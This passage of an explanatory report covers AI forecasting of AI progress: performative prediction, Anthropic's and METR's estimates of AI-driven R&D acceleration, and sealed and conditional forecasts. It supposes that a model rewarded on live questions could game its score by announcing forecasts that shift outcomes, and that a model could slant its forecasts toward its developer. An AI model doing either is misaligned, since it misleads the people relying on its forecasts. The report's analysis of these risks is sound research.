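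Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134 on these questions. About 29% of the events happened, so a constant forecast at that rate would have scored 0.207, which gives the model a skill of 0.35. Every question was due to resolve within about three months, so the result is evidence about short-term news. The largest of the twelve question groups concerned regulation, government policy and markets, and none of the twelve was about AI research.

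Generated questions can also support backtests. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) combines 287 such questions with an archive that agents can search. On about a quarter of the questions, the agents did worse on average than a constant 50% forecast, with or without the archive. A program can rerun the process for new dates, but choosing events after they have happened brings back the selection problem.

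Automated question writing solves the shortage of questions, but researchers must still wait for the answers, and the outcomes are still not independent. Its best use for long horizons would be to write several hundred questions about AI research now, with answers due every year from 2027 to 2031. Researchers could record the machine forecasts and those of a fixed trend baseline at the same time, then compare their errors at each horizon as the answers arrive.

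## When AI forecasts its own development

Recording machine forecasts now and scoring them in 2031 works only if the forecasts don't affect the outcomes, but in AI research they may. People can act on a published forecast. AI systems also do a growing share of the research, so their ability affects the pace of progress they are predicting. A company that builds a forecaster may also benefit more from some predictions than others. Economists and computer scientists have analysed the effects of publishing a forecast in some detail, and two organisations have released data on AI's role in research. There is much less evidence on whether companies' interests affect their systems' forecasts.

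### Forecasts that change what people do

In a 1948 essay on the self-fulfilling prophecy, the sociologist Robert Merton described a solvent bank that fails because depositors hear it is failing and withdraw their money. A forecast can also defeat itself. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a hospital model that flags a patient as likely to be readmitted, prompting staff to arrange follow-up care that prevents it.

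The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked in 1954 whether anyone could publish a correct forecast if people react to it. They showed that it is possible in principle, provided that the forecaster knows how people will react and the outcome changes continuously with the announcement. Suppose that announcing a probability *p* that AI will pass some benchmark this year makes the true chance 0.2 + 0.5*p*, because laboratories put more effort into goals that look reachable. Announcing 20% makes the chance 30%, and announcing 80% makes it 60%. Only one announcement comes true:

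$$p=0.2+0.5p\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=0.4$$

Mathematicians call a forecast that stays correct after people react to it a fixed point. Depending on how laboratories react, there may be several fixed points or none. If laboratories ignore goals with low forecasts and crowd into goals with high ones, either a low or a high forecast could come true once published, so accuracy gives no reason to choose between them. If the chance of reaching a goal is 80% after any forecast below 50% and 20% after any other forecast, every published forecast is wrong.

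Reactions like these also undermine the Brier score, which reliably rewards honest probabilities only if the forecast doesn't affect the true chance. If announcing a probability *p* makes the event's chance 0.2 + 0.5*p*, the expected score is 0.2 + 0.1*p*, which is lowest, and therefore best, at *p* = 0. A forecaster who announces 0% scores 0.20 on average, although the event then has a 20% chance of happening. A forecaster who announces 40% is correct, because the chance is then 40%, but scores 0.24 on average. Announcing 0% scores better because it makes the event rarer and therefore easier to predict.

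### Stable and optimal forecasts

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of models that influence what they predict. They write *D*(θ) for the distribution of outcomes when people act on a model with parameters θ, and ℓ for the loss, such as the squared error. The theory distinguishes two kinds of model:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(Z;\theta)\qquad\quad \theta_{\text{optimal}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

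A stable model is the best fit to the outcomes it brings about, so retraining on those outcomes would not change it. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is scored on the outcomes it brings about. In the benchmark example, a forecast of 40% is stable and a forecast of 0% is optimal.

Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε limits how far outcomes move when the model changes, γ measures how strongly the loss curves, and β limits how fast its slope can change. For the squared error of a single probability, γ/β is 1. In the example, ε is 0.5, so a forecaster who starts at 20% and keeps updating to the observed frequency moves to 30%, 35% and 37.5%, halving the distance to the stable forecast of 40% each time. With stronger or abrupt reactions, retraining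 may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is always on the opposite side of 50% from the forecast, so retraining alternates between 0% and 100%.

Even when retraining converges, the result can be poor. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the stable model can have the highest loss. This happens in a steeper version of the benchmark example, where the true chance is 0.1 + 0.8*p*. Retraining leads to a forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25. Announcing 0% makes the chance 10%, announcing 100% makes it 90%, and either scores 0.10. But those better scores come from influencing the outcome, so a laboratory that wants information should prefer the stable forecast. When people react only weakly to the forecast, the choice hardly matters. For a chance of 0.38 + 0.05*p*, the stable forecast is 40% and the optimal one is 39.4%.

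### Scoring a model on ideas it has suggested

A system that suggests research ideas can influence its own score if the test is whether later papers carry them out. Suppose researchers would have pursued 20% of its ideas anyway and, on seeing the list, take up a quarter of the rest. The hit rate doubles to 40%, although the system is no better at forecasting. Retraining on the new papers then reinforces its tendency to predict the themes it already suggests most often. The system could settle into accurately predicting a literature that it has helped to narrow. Tests on past papers, such as IdeaForecastBench, avoid this problem because the researchers never saw the ideas.

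There is some evidence that AI suggestions overlap. In *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, the biographies and publication titles of 24 researchers and asked it to suggest one research direction for each. Four of the researchers received suggestions that formed two near-duplicate pairs, both about measuring uncertainty in medical image analysis.

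Xu and colleagues then built a system that writes several candidate directions for each researcher and penalises those similar to directions it has already chosen for others. In a test on 95 AI researchers, the average similarity between a direction and its closest neighbour was 0.704 with simple prompting. Using more detailed profiles and choosing among several candidates lowered it to 0.663, and adding the penalty lowered it to 0.608. A language model rated the final directions as fitting the researchers almost as well as those chosen without the penalty, so some of the overlap is easy to remove. But they report no comparison with the researchers' own next projects, which may overlap just as much, and they did not test whether anyone followed the suggestions.

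Studies of published papers provide mixed evidence. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) analysed 41.3 million papers and linked AI adoption to a 4.63% smaller range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others. The study attributes the narrowing to a shift towards data-rich fields, which could happen without AI systems suggesting topics.

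*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that authors cited 11.9% more books and somewhat newer work after they began using language models. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) found more varied references in papers written with language models, but warns that some of the extra citations may be only weakly relevant. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) links AI adoption to more novel combinations. None of these results isolates the effect of AI suggestions, and a researcher can cite a wide range of work while asking the same question as everyone else.

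The clearest experiment on visibility is the Music Lab study, described in *Recommender systems, stigmergy, and the tyranny of popularity* (2025), in which people were far more likely to play songs that a website had initially advertised, largely regardless of quality. *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023) summarises a theoretical result that a perfectly accurate recommender quickly narrows its users' interests, while random choices and a larger pool of items slow the process. PreScience's simulated literature also became more uniform, but it included no human researchers. AI suggestions could plausibly narrow research, but none of this work shows that they have.

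### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on AI's part in its own development. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of how much of Anthropic's AI research and development Claude performs. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

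By August, Claude led about 26% of the work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. Claude models produced both the descriptions and the ratings, so any tendency to overstate AI's role would affect both.

The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If the tasks Claude leads had taken 26% of working time and now took none, research would be only 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. This limit on the gain from speeding up one part of a process is known as Amdahl's law. Claude's help on other tasks would increase the gain, and the time people spend supervising Claude would reduce it.

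Staff estimates are higher. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as without it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that the true figure is somewhat lower. METR (2026) objected to the use of another staff survey in an Anthropic risk report, citing the survey's small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

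METR later examined the effect on progress directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main result was that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

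METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot check that figure properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues for a share below 50%. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument concerns the compute used for experiments. A company whose researchers work faster has good reason to buy more experimental compute. In a model that gives research labour a weight of 0.55 and experimental compute a weight of 0.45, doubling both would double progress, and labour would account for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The dispute is partly about what counts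 as a cause, since AI's help would itself have prompted the extra spending. The distinction still matters to a forecaster because a company can run out of money or chips.

### How feedback breaks a constant-rate forecast

A simple growth equation shows what is at stake. Let *S* be the efficiency of AI software, *L* the amount of research labour and *K* the computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to *L*^0.55 × *K*^0.45. Adding a term for ideas becoming harder to find, with a strength β (unrelated to the β in the retraining condition), gives:

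$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt}=g\,L^{0.55}K^{0.45}S^{-\beta}$$

Extrapolating at a constant rate assumes that the right-hand side does not change. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that it used to be roughly constant because growth in staff and compute made up for ideas becoming harder to find. If AI does the research, so that *L* rises in proportion to *S*, and *K* stays fixed, the growth rate varies as *S* to the power 0.55 − β. In each case in the table, the first doubling of efficiency takes twelve months.

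| Strength of diminishing returns (β) | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Time for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 14.3 months | 24.0 months | 87 months |
| 0.55 | 12.0 months | 12.0 months | 60 months |
| 0.30 | 10.1 months | 6.0 months | 44 months |

A constant-rate forecast of 60 months is right only in the middle row. It is 16 months too late when diminishing returns are weak and 27 months too early when they are strong. All three cases begin with the same twelve-month doubling, so data from the first year would barely distinguish them. If the acceleration in the bottom row continued, efficiency would double infinitely many times in a little over six years. That is impossible, so some limit not included in the equation would have to slow the process.

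Computing power, *K*, is one possible limit. If extra labour is useless without extra experiments, the pace of research depends on *K*, and the old trend returns as long as *K* grows fast enough to offset new ideas becoming harder to find. Human review is another possible limit, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that reviewing code had already become the constraint at Anthropic. If people must still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research can never run more than ten times as fast. Progress would then level off at a constant rate again, but one far higher than any in the earlier data.

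Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is hard to weigh because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace of progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour must become four to nine times as productive. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she roughly estimates that sustaining the faster pace now requires a tenfold gain. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold. The two figures are close, but METR's doubts about such surveys and the wide range in Cotra's own estimate weaken the support this provides.

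Faster progress alone does not prove feedback. The pace had already almost doubled in spring 2024, nearly two years before Claude led even 1% of Anthropic's research. Ho and colleagues, whose data show that speedup, also tested their detection method on artificial data. It usually detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it raised a false alarm in 38% of cases with no acceleration. If a forecaster initially gives a doubling a 10% chance, an alarm should raise that to only about 23%, even if the method never misses a doubling.

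A language model has an extra disadvantage in forecasting AI progress because its training data ends before its own release. Without search, it has no record of what it can do or how much it has sped up its developer's work, so its forecasts will tend to start from an outdated pace of progress. The obvious correction is to put the latest measurements in the prompt.

### What people expected from accelerated research

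*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) collected human forecasts of this feedback. It asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters whether progress would become three times as fast before 2029, meaning that some two-year period would bring as much relative growth in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute is the computing power that older algorithms would have needed to match a newer model. A constant-rate extrapolation predicts no such speedup.

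| Condition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

A superforecaster who held both of the group's median views, an 8% chance overall and an 18% chance if the condition was met, could give the condition at most a 44% chance (0.08/0.18). Anything higher would push the overall forecast above 8%. The experts' two figures were nearly identical, which means that they either expected the condition to be met or thought it made little difference. But medians of different people's answers need not fit together this way, and several answers differed by orders of magnitude, so the pilot is only suggestive.

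Nobody can score the threefold question yet. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt's shorter-range forecast was a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate is well above that, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. Greenblatt seems to have underestimated the feedback despite modelling it explicitly, and a constant-rate forecast would have done worse.

### Who gains from the answer

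Forecasts and estimates of AI progress have consequences for the companies that make them. Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra describes it, sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic's best guess was a little under two. The company suspected that this was an overestimate but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low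 but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The public statement was therefore more definite than the private one. This is evidence that the company did not disclose everything, but it does not show why. Anthropic could also gain from a high estimate, which might impress investors or support its chief executive's call for the whole industry to slow down. Outsiders cannot correct the figure by assuming it is biased in a particular direction, because the company has reasons to prefer both high and low estimates.

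There seems to be no published test of whether language models slant forecasts about their own developers. Bansal and colleagues found that models did not favour their own ideas when predicting experimental results, but those ideas had no bearing on any company's future. Training a model to discuss AI progress in a particular way could introduce a slant. So could rewarding a model for its score on live questions whose outcomes its forecasts influence, because the model could then score better by announcing forecasts that make events more predictable.

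A simple test could check whether models' forecasts are biased toward their own developers. Researchers could give Claude, GPT and Gemini models identical records of benchmark scores, labeled as Anthropic's in one version and OpenAI's in the other, and ask each model to forecast next year's score. A difference between the two versions would not be enough to show bias, because the company names might carry real information. But if Claude models' forecasts were six points higher with the Anthropic label and the other models' were only one point higher, the extra five points would suggest that Claude models are biased toward Anthropic.

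### Sealed forecasts

A forecaster can avoid influencing events by keeping the forecast secret until the outcome is known. To prove later that nobody altered it, the forecaster publishes a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from the text and changes if the text does. Forecasters must eventually publish all their secret forecasts, because otherwise a company could reveal only its successes.

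A sealed forecast can't be used for planning, so a better design would seal a random half of the forecasts and publish the rest. Suppose a system writes 200 research ideas and 100 of them, chosen at random, are published. If later papers carry out 35 of the published ideas and 20 of the sealed ones, the sealed rate of 20% measures foresight, and the 15-point difference estimates the effect of publishing. With these numbers, the 95% interval for the effect is about 3 to 27 points. The experiment would also provide the missing evidence on whether AI suggestions redirect research. But it could overestimate the effect if published ideas draw researchers away from the sealed ones, which would lower the sealed rate.

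Secrecy does nothing about feedback from AI's own work, which continues whether or not anyone publishes a forecast.

### Forecasts that depend on a decision

A forecaster can state what would happen under each response to a forecast instead of hiding the forecast. In the benchmark example, suppose the chance is 20% if laboratories make no special effort and 70% if they do, and that announcing a forecast of *p* leads them to make the effort with probability *p*. The overall chance is 0.2(1 − *p*) + 0.7*p*, which is the same 0.2 + 0.5*p* as before. Announcing a different *p* changes the overall chance but not the two conditional forecasts. Forecasts for several growth rates of computing power could handle feedback similarly, by separating uncertainty about the limit from uncertainty about its effect.

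A conditional forecast can mislead readers who take it as an estimate of a policy's effect. Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and a law restricting AI passes 60% of the time when progress is fast and 20% when it is slow. Without the law, AI has an 80% chance of reaching some milestone if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. The law lowers both chances by ten percentage points. A perfectly accurate forecaster would still give the milestone a 55% chance if the law passes and 40% if it does not, because the law is more likely to pass when progress is fast.

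As a possible solution, Alexander discusses forecasting many combinations of background conditions and comparing cases that differ only in the policy. Ten yes/no conditions make 1,024 combinations, too many for people to forecast but feasible for machines. At least one company tries something similar, but there are no studies of how well it works.

There is little evidence on how accurately AI systems answer conditional questions, and it is somewhat old. About a year before Alexander's November 2026 essay, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they partly misunderstood the task. The experts Alexander spoke to would not guess whether current systems beat an average intelligent person, though they thought top superforecasters were still better. The institute is preparing a new test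 and is also using the strategy game Freeciv, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and observe the effect directly.

Most real-world conditional questions are never resolved. For example, a forecast of a law's effects is void if the law does not pass. If each condition has a 10% chance of being met, collecting 660 scorable answers takes about 6,600 questions.

### Several forecasters

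Using models from several companies would dilute any slant towards a single developer. It helps less with ordinary errors, many of which the models are likely to share. If five forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only 32%. The models should also submit their forecasts at the same time, because a model that has read the other forecasts is no longer independent.

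Outside evaluators have a different weakness, which is that they can depend on the developer they are assessing. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it for its assessment. METR still relied on the company for access and for permission to publish the evidence.

Averaging forecasts cannot remove a bias that all the developers share, such as one that comes from an interest in making AI progress look fast. Comparing the average with a fixed trend would show whether the forecasts differ from the trend in the same direction. But if AI does speed up its own development, good forecasters would also predict faster progress than the trend, so this comparison alone could not show whether the forecasts were biased or well founded.
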